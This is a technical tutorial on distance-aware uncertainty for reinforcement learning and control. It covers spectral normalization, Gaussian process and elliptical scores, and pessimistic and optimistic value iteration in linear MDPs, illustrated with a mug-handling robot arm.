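# Single-model distance-aware uncertainty in reinforcement learning and control

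## What does it mean for a controller to know that a situation is unfamiliar?

A controller "knows" that a situation is unfamiliar only in the sense that some computable quantity is reliably higher there and some part of the system acts on it. Distance-aware uncertainty methods provide such a quantity by attaching to each output of a neural network a number that grows as the input moves away from the training data. In reinforcement learning and control, the output is a decision, such as how hard to brake or where to move a gripper, or a prediction that informs a decision, such as how well a plan will turn out. The number is useful because a learned controller is usually dependable near its training data and much less so elsewhere, and an ordinary network's output doesn't indicate when the input is far from that data. Single-model methods compute the number from one trained network, while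 the better-known alternative trains several networks and measures their disagreement.

### A robot arm and its vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm moves mugs from a table to a drying rack. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment through the joint angles and the mug's position or, in practice, the camera images that stand in for them. The *action* a is the next command, such as a small displacement of the gripper. After each action, the robot receives a *reward* r, a number that encodes the task: 1 when the mug stands in the rack, −1 when it breaks, and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *policy* π maps states to actions, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

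Two learned functions help in that search. The *value function* Q(s,a) estimates the return if the arm takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A *dynamics model* predicts the next state s′ from s and a, so a computer can simulate a movement before the arm makes it.

In offline reinforcement learning the arm learns from a fixed dataset, perhaps a year of logs from a human operator, without making trials of its own. This has obvious appeal in medicine, where *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) uses previously collected records without any active trial. Training pushes Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′, including ones that never occur in the logs. The network can only extrapolate values for those actions, and the maximum selects the extrapolations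 that err upwards. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation, which the policy then exploits. A learner that could act would correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and seeing it fail, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, but the arm has only the logs.

The source of unfamiliarity also changes between training and use. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that training updates use only states from the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. Once the policy runs, it can move the arm into states that are not in any log.

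### Missing data, chance, and false confidence

A prediction about the mug can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. The logs may contain no mug with a broken handle, for example, and a few examples would settle how to grip one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes this uncertainty as high at an input missing from the training set and lower once that input is added. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data does not reduce, as when a wet mug slips one time in twenty. For a robot, it arises when demonstrators solve a task in several valid ways or when the outcome of a contact is random, according to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026).

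Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between chance and unfamiliarity a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the features. If the arm had a moisture sensor, for example, some of the slipping would no longer count as chance. Papers also use the terms differently. *TRIAGE* (2026) builds a robot's control loop on the sensible idea that different kinds of uncertainty need different corrections, but it applies "aleatoric" to deviations in the distribution of observations, many of which would count as unfamiliarity under the definitions above.

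An ordinary neural network can be wrong far from its training data and give no sign of it. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that classifiers of this type become almost certain of their predictions far from the data. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Because there are finitely many regions, a ray going outwards from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class's output changes at its own constant rate with distance. The gap between the largest output and the others therefore grows without limit, and the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, gives the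 class with the largest output a probability that approaches 1. The result holds for almost every direction, as long as no region gives two classes identical weights. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards does not remove the effect.

The proof needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also concerns classifiers, but a value network made of ReLUs with a linear output has the same geometry. Far from the data, Q continues along a slope that is as likely to go up as down, and taking the maximum over actions selects the ones whose Q goes up. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored examples, instead returns nearly equal probabilities for all classes once the input is far enough away.

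### Distance awareness

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give the missing property a formal definition, as the basis for a method they call the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Let X be the space of inputs, with a metric d_X that reflects meaningful differences, and let X_IND be the part of it that the training data cover. A predictive distribution p(y|x) is *input distance aware* if it has some summary statistic u(x), such as its entropy or variance, with

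u(x) = v( d(x, X_IND) ), where d(x, X_IND) = E[ d_X(x, x′) ] over x′ in X_IND,

and v is a monotonic function.

The definition depends heavily on the distance metric but doesn't specify which differences should count. A mug two centimetres further left and a mug full of hot tea may differ from the training images by the same number of pixels. Averaging the distances also causes a problem. Suppose half the demonstrations put the mug at the far left of the table and half at the far right. A mug in the middle, where no demonstration put one, has the same average distance to the data as a mug at either end, so a statistic that followed the formula exactly would not mark it as less familiar. The Gaussian process variance, which Liu and colleagues offer as their model case, is higher for the mug in the middle if its length scale is short enough, because nearby examples dominate it. The definition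 is more useful for describing what happens far from all the data than as a formula for computing uncertainty.

They justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. Outside the training domain the true labels could be anything, so the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss uses the learned distribution inside the domain and spreads its probability evenly outside. To combine the two, it needs to estimate whether an input x lies inside the domain, which requires some notion of distance. They concede that an even spread is too cautious when the novel input resembles a known class, such as a pickup truck when trucks are a known class.

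A **Gaussian process** is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a kernel k(z,z′) that sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. A common kernel is exp(−‖z−z′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ decides what counts as near. Given training inputs Z, the matrix K of kernel values among them and a small noise term λ, the posterior variance at a new input z is

u(z) = k(z,z) − k(z,Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z,z).

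The first term is the uncertainty before any data, here equal to 1, and the rest is the reduction due to the data. With a single training example and negligible λ, the variance is 0 at the example, about 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and above 0.999 at 3ℓ. The variance depends on where the data lie, not on the outcomes observed there, so an unfamiliar but harmless situation can have as high a variance as a dangerous one.

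Inverting the matrix takes the most computation, which grows with the cube of the number of examples. Liu and colleagues replace the kernel with a fixed number of random features, which turns the variance into an elliptical score, a length measured with the inverse covariance of the training features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that with finitely many features, the variance wrongly shrinks towards zero everywhere as data accumulate. In their one-dimensional example, the variance in a region without data is large after a thousand training points but almost zero after a million. They use a small set of learned reference inputs instead, but in a similar test by Liu and colleagues, the average prediction from this approximation failed to return to the neutral starting value away from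 the data.

Distances between raw images mean little, so these methods measure distance after a *feature map* h, usually every layer of a network except the last. This can cause **feature collapse**, in which different inputs map to nearly the same feature vector and a novel input looks familiar. Nothing in training forces the features to preserve a distinction that the task never needed. If every mug in the training logs was empty, the features may encode the handle's position but not the mug's contents, so a full mug gets the same low uncertainty score as an empty one. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about large pre-trained robot policies, whose last layer may keep only the information needed for the motion command.

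A model can classify well even when its uncertainty fails to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained Gaussian process classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the uncertainty separated these from photographs of house numbers. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One model with an unconstrained feature map classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy but had an AUROC of 0.498. A version with a constrained map scored 0.959, though it also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

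The bi-Lipschitz condition requires the feature distance ‖h(x)−h(x′)‖ to lie between L₁ and L₂ times the input distance, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The usual way to approach it is **spectral normalization**, which limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, meaning the most the matrix can stretch any direction. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) estimates this norm with little computation by power iteration, a method based on repeated multiplication. Whenever the norm exceeds a chosen bound c, training scales the matrix so that its norm equals c. That alone only limits stretching. Residual connections, in which each block adds its input to its output to give x + g(x), protect against collapse. If g can stretch distances by at most α < 1, the block cannot shrink them below a fraction 1−α of their original size. This guarantee weakens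 quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and eleven blocks, distances can shrink to 0.5¹¹ of their original size, or about one two-thousandth. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible once a network compresses its input, and they tune c to balance distance preservation against accuracy.

**Feature density** dispenses with the Gaussian process. Fit a probability density to the training features and treat low density as novelty. With a Gaussian of mean μ and covariance Σ, the density depends on the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

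(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ),

which rescales each direction by how much the training features varied along it, so that a small step counts as large where the data hardly moved. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the distance to the closest class mean. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a variant that first scales all feature vectors to unit length, because their raw length otherwise sways the score. Most policies and value networks have no classes, and there a single Gaussian or an unlabelled mixture can take the place of the class means. The method is crude but competitive. On the same pairing of CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Mukhoti and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.979 with densities on spectrally normalized features, against 0.977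 for the better of two scores from a five-network ensemble. When the unfamiliar images came from the more similar CIFAR-100, the ensemble led by 0.921 to 0.913.

### What an ensemble costs

A deep ensemble, the method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), consists of M networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat this as the gold standard, and say it needs M times the compute, memory and storage of one network, with M = 5 common. A control loop has to run all M networks at every step. If a policy takes 15 milliseconds to run and a robot arm needs a command every 20, running five networks in sequence takes 75 milliseconds and misses the deadline, while running them in parallel needs five times the hardware.

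Keller and colleagues compared the computing time of two uncertainty measures on SmolVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One was a Gaussian process head attached to the features of the trained policy, without changing it. The other was the disagreement between two separately trained policies. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 GPU-minutes with the head and 38.8 with the pair, or about a tenth of a second per situation compared with four to five seconds. A robot can wait several seconds before it begins a task, but hardly in the middle of a grasp.

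Liu and colleagues point out that if every member of an ensemble extrapolates with the same false confidence, the average does too. In their two-dimensional tests, an ensemble of ten was uncertain near the boundary between classes but confident far from all the data. Single-model distance scores take less computation and measure how well the data cover an input, but they do not represent the different functions that might fit those data equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the reliability of these scores is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

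### A penalty, a limit, a gate

A score can enter a controller while it learns, while it plans, or while it acts.

When used as a *penalty during learning*, the uncertainty estimate u(s,a) lowers the estimated value of poorly covered state-action pairs, for example by replacing the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − βu(s,a). This pessimism counters the overestimation described above. The controller now favors a way of flinging the mug at the rack that isn't in the logged data only if the extra return it predicts outweighs the uncertainty penalty. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related family of methods that learn a value function meant to lie strictly below the true one.

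When the score is used as a *limit on planning*, it applies to imagined states. The planner feeds each state predicted by the dynamics model back into the model to predict the next, so errors compound. The planner can use the score along the way to shorten or discard a rollout once it drifts out of the covered region. *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) models the unknown behaviour of a robot's surroundings with Gaussian processes, updates them as data arrive, and carries the mean and covariance through the rollout.

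A *gate at run time* checks the actual state and interrupts the controller when that state is unfamiliar. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) uses this approach to teach a robot arm. As Gaussian process uncertainty rises towards a threshold, the arm's stiffness drops, so it holds less firmly to its intended path. The arm stalls, the human teacher takes over, and the teacher's corrections refine the policy.

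These uses require different properties of the uncertainty score. Picking the ten situations out of a hundred that most deserve a human's attention depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order is harmless. A penalty also depends on their scale, because β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. A gate is applied to one situation at a time, with nothing to rank it against, so it needs a threshold that keeps its meaning from day to day. Setting that threshold is a separate statistical problem.

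Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues show how an uncertainty threshold can lose its meaning. Many recent robot policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in T small steps. In their test, the variance reported by BayesDiff, an earlier method that tracks uncertainty through those steps, halves whenever T doubles, although the policy's actual uncertainty has not changed. A threshold tuned at 10 steps would be ten times too high at 100 and might never be exceeded. If the variance shrinks in the same proportion for every situation, the ranking of situations by variance stays the same.

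The ranking of situations by uncertainty can also be wrong, and its accuracy depends on which situations are compared. Across ten household tasks, the head that Keller and colleagues built ranked tasks by success about as well as the two-policy ensemble, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. Counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Within a task, after ten rounds of further training, the AUROC for telling failures from successes was only 0.57 for that head, 0.61 for a variant that reads a later layer, and 0.55 for the ensemble. Part of this weakness is due to the test, because 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated runs of the same starting situation, which no score computed beforehand could predict. But a gate on a robot that already has its task must work within that task, where the measured ranking was close to chance.

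## When does distance in feature space bound the error of a value estimate?

Most uncertainty scores for neural networks do not guarantee a bound on the error. The elliptical score does in the linear Markov decision process, an idealised setting where a fixed multiple of the score bounds the error of a value update at all states and actions simultaneously. Neural networks violate most of the conditions for this guarantee, so it helps to see where the proof uses each one.

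### The linear Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the formal version of the robot's task, in which the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The theory mostly considers episodes of H steps without discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1, so a return is at most H. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study processes that are linear in a feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. At every step,

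P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ μ(s′) and r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ θ.

The learner knows φ from the start but not the vector θ or the d functions in μ, which can differ from step to step.

This has a strong consequence for the *Bellman backup* of a function V, meaning the expected reward plus the expected value of V at the next state:

(BV)(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) = φ(s,a)ᵀ w, where w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′).

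The backup is linear in φ for any V, even a nonlinear one. It also follows that two state-action pairs with the same feature vector have the same expected reward and the same distribution of next states.

This assumption is stronger than linearity of the values. Jin and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that if backups under every policy turn linear value functions into linear ones, the transitions must be linear in φ. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) cites earlier results showing that a learner may need exponentially many samples even when the optimal value function is exactly linear in the features. The distinction matters for deep reinforcement learning because the last layer of a value network is usually linear. This makes the network's Q linear in its features but does not guarantee that the backup of Q is linear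 in them too.

### From ridge regression to the score

Suppose the logs contain n transitions at some step, with features φ₁, …, φₙ and targets yᵢ = rᵢ + V(s′ᵢ). Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which gives

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI.

The matrix Λ records how much data lies along each direction of feature space. In a linear process, each target equals φᵢᵀw plus a chance deviation εᵢ with mean zero. Substituting this into the formula for ŵ gives the error of the estimated backup at any pair with features φ:

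φᵀw − φᵀŵ = λφᵀΛ⁻¹w − φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ φᵢεᵢ.

The first term is the bias from shrinking the weights towards zero, and the second is the noise in the targets. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with lengths measured by Λ⁻¹, pulls the same factor out of both:

|φᵀw − φᵀŵ| ≤ ( √λ‖w‖ + ‖Σ φᵢεᵢ‖ ) · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where the second norm is also measured by Λ⁻¹. The factor on the right is the elliptical score. Everything in the brackets is the same for all states and actions, so any number β at least as large as the bracket makes β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) a bound on the backup error everywhere.

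How large β must be depends on how the learner obtained V. For a V fixed in advance, the noise term is of order H√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. In practice, V comes from regressions at later steps on the same episodes, so its errors can be correlated with the noise. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every V that their algorithm could produce, which raises β to order dH. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020; a different Jin) uses the same argument for offline data. It also shows that using a separate batch of episodes for each step reduces β to order H√d, although each regression then has only 1/H of the data.

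### Ninety-nine grips by the handle

Take a robot with a single decision, whether to grip a mug by the handle, with features (1,0), or by the rim, with features (0,1). The reward is 1 if the mug reaches the rack and 0 otherwise. The logs contain 99 handle grips, of which 80 succeeded, and no rim grips. With λ = 1,

Λ = diag(100, 1) and ŵ = (0.80, 0).

The handle grip scores √(1/100) = 0.1 and the rim grip scores 1. Jin and colleagues interpret the inverse square of the score as an effective number of samples in that direction. This number is 100 for the handle and 1 for the rim, including one sample that the ridge term contributes to each. If every state-action pair has its own coordinate, the effective number is the visit count plus λ.

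The elliptical score shrinks with the length of the feature vector, so it is not quite a distance to the data. The vector (0.5, 0) lies away from the training point (1, 0) but scores 0.05, half the training point's score, and the zero vector scores 0. This is correct for a linear function, because its value at the origin is zero by definition and the known slope determines the values in between. With a neural network, however, an unfamiliar input with a short feature vector can look more familiar than the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, which is measured from the mean of the training features, would flag the same vector.

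As van Amersfoort and colleagues object, the elliptical score for finite features is small for every input once the data cover all d directions well. This is a defect when the linear model is only an approximation, but not in a linear process, where d well-estimated weights determine the backup everywhere.

Suppose the robot meets a full mug for the first time, and the network also maps gripping it by the handle to (1,0). The score is 0.1 and the predicted reward is 0.80, the same as for an empty mug. If the full mug always spills and earns 0, the error is 0.80. With 9,999 logged grips of empty mugs and the same success rate, the score falls to 0.01, but the error stays at about 0.80. The derivation's assumption that each target equals φᵀw plus zero-mean noise is false here, because no single w gives the right answer for both mugs. The algebra after that step is still valid, but the resulting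 inequality bounds the error only for the empty mug.

### Adding the score and subtracting it

The algorithm from Jin and colleagues, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), adds the score to encourage exploration. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits ŵ to the targets r + max Q(s′,a′) and then sets

Q(s,a) = min{ φ(s,a)ᵀŵ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)), H }.

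During the episode, the algorithm takes the action with the highest Q. If β is of order dH, then with high probability this Q is at least the optimal value everywhere. Each action the algorithm chooses is therefore either good or yields data that shrinks its bonus.

In the mug example with β = 1, the handle scores 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 and the rim scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the arm tries the rim. If the mug breaks, the rim's score falls to √(1/2), or about 0.71, and the arm goes back to the handle.

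Jin and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total difference over all episodes between the optimal return and the return of the policy in use. After K episodes, or T = HK steps, the regret is at most of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is its main advantage when states are camera images. The bound on average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Directly adapting algorithms for one-step problems would give a regret that grows exponentially in H.

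The bound is less useful as a guide to setting β. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, β = dH is 100 when d = 10 and H = 10, while the largest possible return is 10. The bonus for a direction then falls below that return only after more than 100 effective samples.

Offline, the robot can't try the rim to find out. Jin, Yang and Wang therefore flip the sign in what they call **pessimistic value iteration**:

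Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵ − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)),

with negative results raised to 0 and results above the largest possible remaining return cut down to it. The handle now gets 0.70 and the rim 0, and the arm stays with the handle.

Their analysis explains why the penalty is necessary. Let ι(s,a) be the true backup minus the estimated Q. For a policy π̂ that always takes the action with the highest estimate, the shortfall against the optimal policy π\* is at most

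Σ E_π\*[ι] − Σ E_π̂[ι],

where each sum runs over the steps of an episode and each expectation over the pairs that the named policy visits. The second term is the troublesome one, because the same data produced both the errors and the policy. Imagine many grips that are all equally bad. An estimate based on one trial is ten times as noisy as one based on a hundred, so the highest estimate will often belong to a grip with hardly any trials. Jin, Yang and Wang call this spurious correlation.

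If the penalty is at least as large as the backup error everywhere, ι is never negative and the second term can only help. ι is also at most twice the penalty, which leaves

shortfall ≤ 2β Σ E_π\*[ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ].

The expectation covers only the pairs on the optimal policy's path, so the data don't have to cover the whole feature space. Logs from an unskilled operator are enough if they contain the directions that a good policy would use, which can be scattered across different episodes. When the data cover those directions in proportion to K, the shortfall is of order d^(3/2)·H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

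The bound becomes useless where the optimal path leaves the data. If the rim grip would have worked every time, the pessimistic robot still keeps breaking one mug in five, because it could not have learned this from its logs. Jin, Yang and Wang turn this observation into a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear process and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the algorithm's shortfall to Σ E_π\*[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] is at least a fixed constant. On this basis, they describe pessimism as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension d and horizon H. Those factors enter through β, which is of order dH, so the upper and lower bounds can still be far apart.

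The pessimistic version fails worse on the full mug than the optimistic one does. The supposed lower bound is 0.70, but the true value is 0. An offline learner chooses the grip because of this bound and has no further data to correct the mistake. LSVI-UCB would record the spill, although its regression would then average full and empty mugs under one feature vector.

### The price of a bound that holds everywhere

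In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) object that subtracting a penalty at every state and action is more pessimistic than necessary, because choosing a policy requires only a lower bound on its return from the initial state. For each policy, they consider every value function in some class that satisfies the Bellman equation on the data to within a small tolerance. They use the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to the initial state as the lower bound, then choose the policy with the highest bound.

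A pointwise lower bound, which is computed separately for each state, can be looser than a bound computed over whole value functions. Suppose the data establish that a first action leads with equal probability to one of two unfamiliar states. The features tie the values of these states together, so that one is 0.5 + u and the other is 0.5 − u, with u unknown between −0.5 and 0.5. Every value function consistent with the data then gives the first action a value of 0.5. The pointwise lower bound gives it a value of 0, because it assigns 0 to both states even though their values must sum to 1.

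For linear value functions, Xie and colleagues prove a bound that uses the same elliptical score, this time averaged over the path of any policy chosen for comparison. The score appears only in their analysis, not in the algorithm. When the set of actions is small, the algorithm needs fewer samples than pessimistic value iteration to reach a given accuracy, by a factor of order d, the number of features. With a hundred features, it would need a hundredth as many samples if the constants were equal.

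Their guarantee also rests on a weaker assumption than linear transitions, namely that backups of functions in the class stay in the class. This assumption is not enough for the pointwise version, because the square root in its penalty is not linear in φ. Subtracting the penalty produces a value function outside the linear class, so the assumption does not apply to its backup.

At least part of the difference in sample size comes from reusing the same data at every step rather than from the pointwise penalties. The batch-splitting variant from Jin, Yang and Wang keeps the pointwise penalty but also removes a factor √d from the error, equivalent to a factor d in samples. Its batches are smaller, however, so it is the better choice only for short episodes with many features.

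The method as stated is also hard to compute, because it requires a pessimistic evaluation of every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues give a practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration, which improves one policy gradually, but they did not test it on benchmarks. Its error shrinks only with the fifth root of the sample size in general and with the cube root for linear functions. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times the data in general and 8 times for linear functions, compared with 4 times for the original method.

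Nearly minimax optimal algorithms for linear Markov decision processes still use an elliptical bonus for optimism, but they weight the regression. LSVI-UCB++, from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), gives less weight to transitions whose next value is highly variable. Its regret is of order d√(H³K), a factor of √(dH) smaller than LSVI-UCB's. This matches the known worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so using an elliptical bonus adds little to worst-case regret.

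Most tasks are easier than the worst case because the best action is usually better than the others by some margin. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) analyzes how much regret an elliptical bonus causes when the smallest such margin, Δ, is positive. It considers algorithms that keep the bonus active throughout learning, an approach it calls persistent ellipsoidal optimism. Over enough episodes, every such algorithm can incur regret of order at least d²H³/Δ. In the process constructed for the proof, many transition directions are unknown, and the learner must either estimate many of them accurately or keep choosing inferior actions.

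Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dH³·log K/Δ for any learning algorithm. The two bounds differ by a factor of d, up to logarithms. That factor may be unavoidable for algorithms that keep an elliptical bonus, or the general lower bound may be too low. Their results don't establish which explanation is correct.

They also prove an upper bound for LSVI-UCB++ of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, whose first term matches their lower bound for elliptical methods. The second term is larger unless the margin Δ is below about 1/(d⁴H²), which is 10⁻⁶ when d = H = 10. The upper bound as a whole therefore matches the lower bound only for margins that small.

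### When a network learns the features

Jin and colleagues also analyse processes that are only approximately linear, where the transition probabilities and reward for every state-action pair lie within ζ of a linear model (in total variation for the probabilities). The regret bound then gains a term of order ζdHT. This term is proportional to the number of steps T, so the bound on average regret per step no longer shrinks to zero. To keep the guarantee, β has to grow with the square root of the number of episodes. The score in a well-covered direction shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus levels off at order ζ√d·H, however much data arrives. If a controller uses a fixed β, its bonus in that direction keeps shrinking toward zero.

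Even a small ζ can add a large loss, of order ζdH² per episode. With ζ = 0.01 and d = H = 10, this is 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, which equals the entire achievable return. ζ must also bound the model's error at the worst state-action pair. If full and empty mugs share a feature vector but never lead to the same next state, any single model is off by at least one half for one of them. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a feature map that merges such states even once, however good it is on average.

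Training also makes Λ out of date, because it changes φ while Λ still contains old feature vectors. LSVI-UCB can update its inverse matrix with little computation by using the Sherman–Morrison formula to add one sample at a time. This works because each sample's features stay fixed, whereas a network's features change during training. Suppose further training swaps the two coordinates, so that handle grips now map to (0,1) and rim grips to (1,0). With the old Λ = diag(100,1), the familiar grip scores 1 and the unfamiliar one 0.1, which is the wrong way round. If the last layer's weights swap too, the network's predictions don't change, so the error doesn't show up in the training loss.

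Passing all stored data through the current network and rebuilding Λ undoes the swap, but requires one network evaluation per stored sample each time. The proof still doesn't apply, because it assumes the features are fixed before the targets arrive, whereas a network adjusts its features to those targets and can fit some of their noise. The β for fixed features is then too small, by an amount that depends on the whole family of feature maps that training could have reached.

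The last layer's regression can also be treated as Bayesian. Jin, Yang and Wang note that with λ = 1, a Gaussian prior on the weights, and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the posterior distribution of w is Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹, so the standard deviation of the predicted value φᵀw is the elliptical score. Instead of adding a bonus, a controller can use Thompson sampling, drawing one weight vector from the posterior at the start of an episode and acting as if it were correct. In the mug example, the handle's sampled value has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.1, and the rim's has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the rim has the higher sampled value in about one draw in five.

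The same calculation links the score to ensembles. Fit several ridge regressions on the same features, add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each one's targets, and shrink each towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The fitted weights then have covariance

Λ⁻¹ (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI) Λ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹,

so the spread of their predictions approaches the elliptical score as the number of regressions grows. Without the added noise and the random starting points, every regression would give the same ŵ, and the spread would be zero even for the rim.

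This equivalence depends on the shared features. The members of a deep ensemble each learn their own feature map, and some may encode whether a mug is full. Their disagreement can then reveal the full mug even when no single member's elliptical score does. If none of them encodes the contents, the ensemble detects the full mug no better than the single network and uses more compute.

The theory of **low-rank Markov decision processes** covers learned features. It uses the same equation as before, P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′), but both φ and μ must be learned. Uehara and colleagues give an online algorithm, REP-UCB, which fits them by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair that makes the recorded next states most probable. It then builds an elliptical bonus from the latest φ, so the features in the matrix are always current. To come within ε of the best policy, REP-UCB needs on the order of d⁴A²/(ε²(1−γ)⁵)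 samples, where A is the number of actions and γ the discount factor. FLAMBE, an earlier method with the same assumptions, needs d⁷A⁹/(ε¹⁰(1−γ)²²). Halving ε multiplies the sample requirement by 4 for REP-UCB and by 1,024 for FLAMBE.

Their offline counterpart, REP-LCB, subtracts the penalty and competes with any policy that the data cover, with coverage measured in the true features. Both results assume that the chosen family of networks contains the true φ and μ, and that the optimiser finds the maximum of the likelihood. The number of actions must also be finite, and the factor A² makes the bound large for a fine grid of arm movements.

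Training features to predict the next state encourages them to separate full from empty mugs, since only full ones spill, provided that the logs contain both. If the logs contain only empty mugs, the likelihood is the same whether or not φ encodes the contents. The offline analysis also assumes that the logged policy and the new policy run in the same process, so the theorem does not cover a robot that first encounters a full mug after deployment.

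## How can visits be counted when no state ever repeats?

If a robot could only be in a few hundred situations, a table of visits would be enough to measure unfamiliarity. The table would record n(s,a), the number of times the robot had tried action a in state s, and the learner would add a bonus c/√n(s,a) to the reward, for some constant c. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give a standard version, in which the value of a state satisfies

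V(s) = max over a of { r̂(s,a) + γÊ[V(s′)] + c/√n(s,a) },

where r̂ and Ê are averages over past visits. The square root reflects the fact that an average of n noisy outcomes has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. If every state-action pair has its own feature coordinate, this bonus is the elliptical score without the ridge term. A bonus that shrinks faster can end exploration too early. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

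A table of visit counts is useless for camera images, because a moving shadow makes every picture of the same mug new, and nearly every count is zero. Counting methods for images therefore have to treat some different images as the same, and they differ mainly in which images they group together.

### A count from two probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which assigns each state a probability ρ based on the states seen so far. They train the model on state s once more and note its new probability ρ′. If the model were a table of n̂ observations that contained s exactly N̂ times, the two probabilities would be

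ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving for N̂ gives the **pseudo-count**:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a model assigns an image of a mug probability 0.02, and one more update on that image raises it to 0.03. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94, out of a total of 97, and the bonus with c = 1 is 0.72. If the update had raised the probability only to 0.021, the pseudo-count would be 19.6, out of a total of 979, and the bonus would be 0.23. The initial probability is the same in both cases, so the pseudo-count also depends on how much one more observation changes the model's estimate.

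Two images are similar under this method if training on one raises the probability of the other. Bellemare and colleagues used a simple pixel-level model called CTS, so a new image counts as partly visited if it contains pixel patterns that have appeared before.

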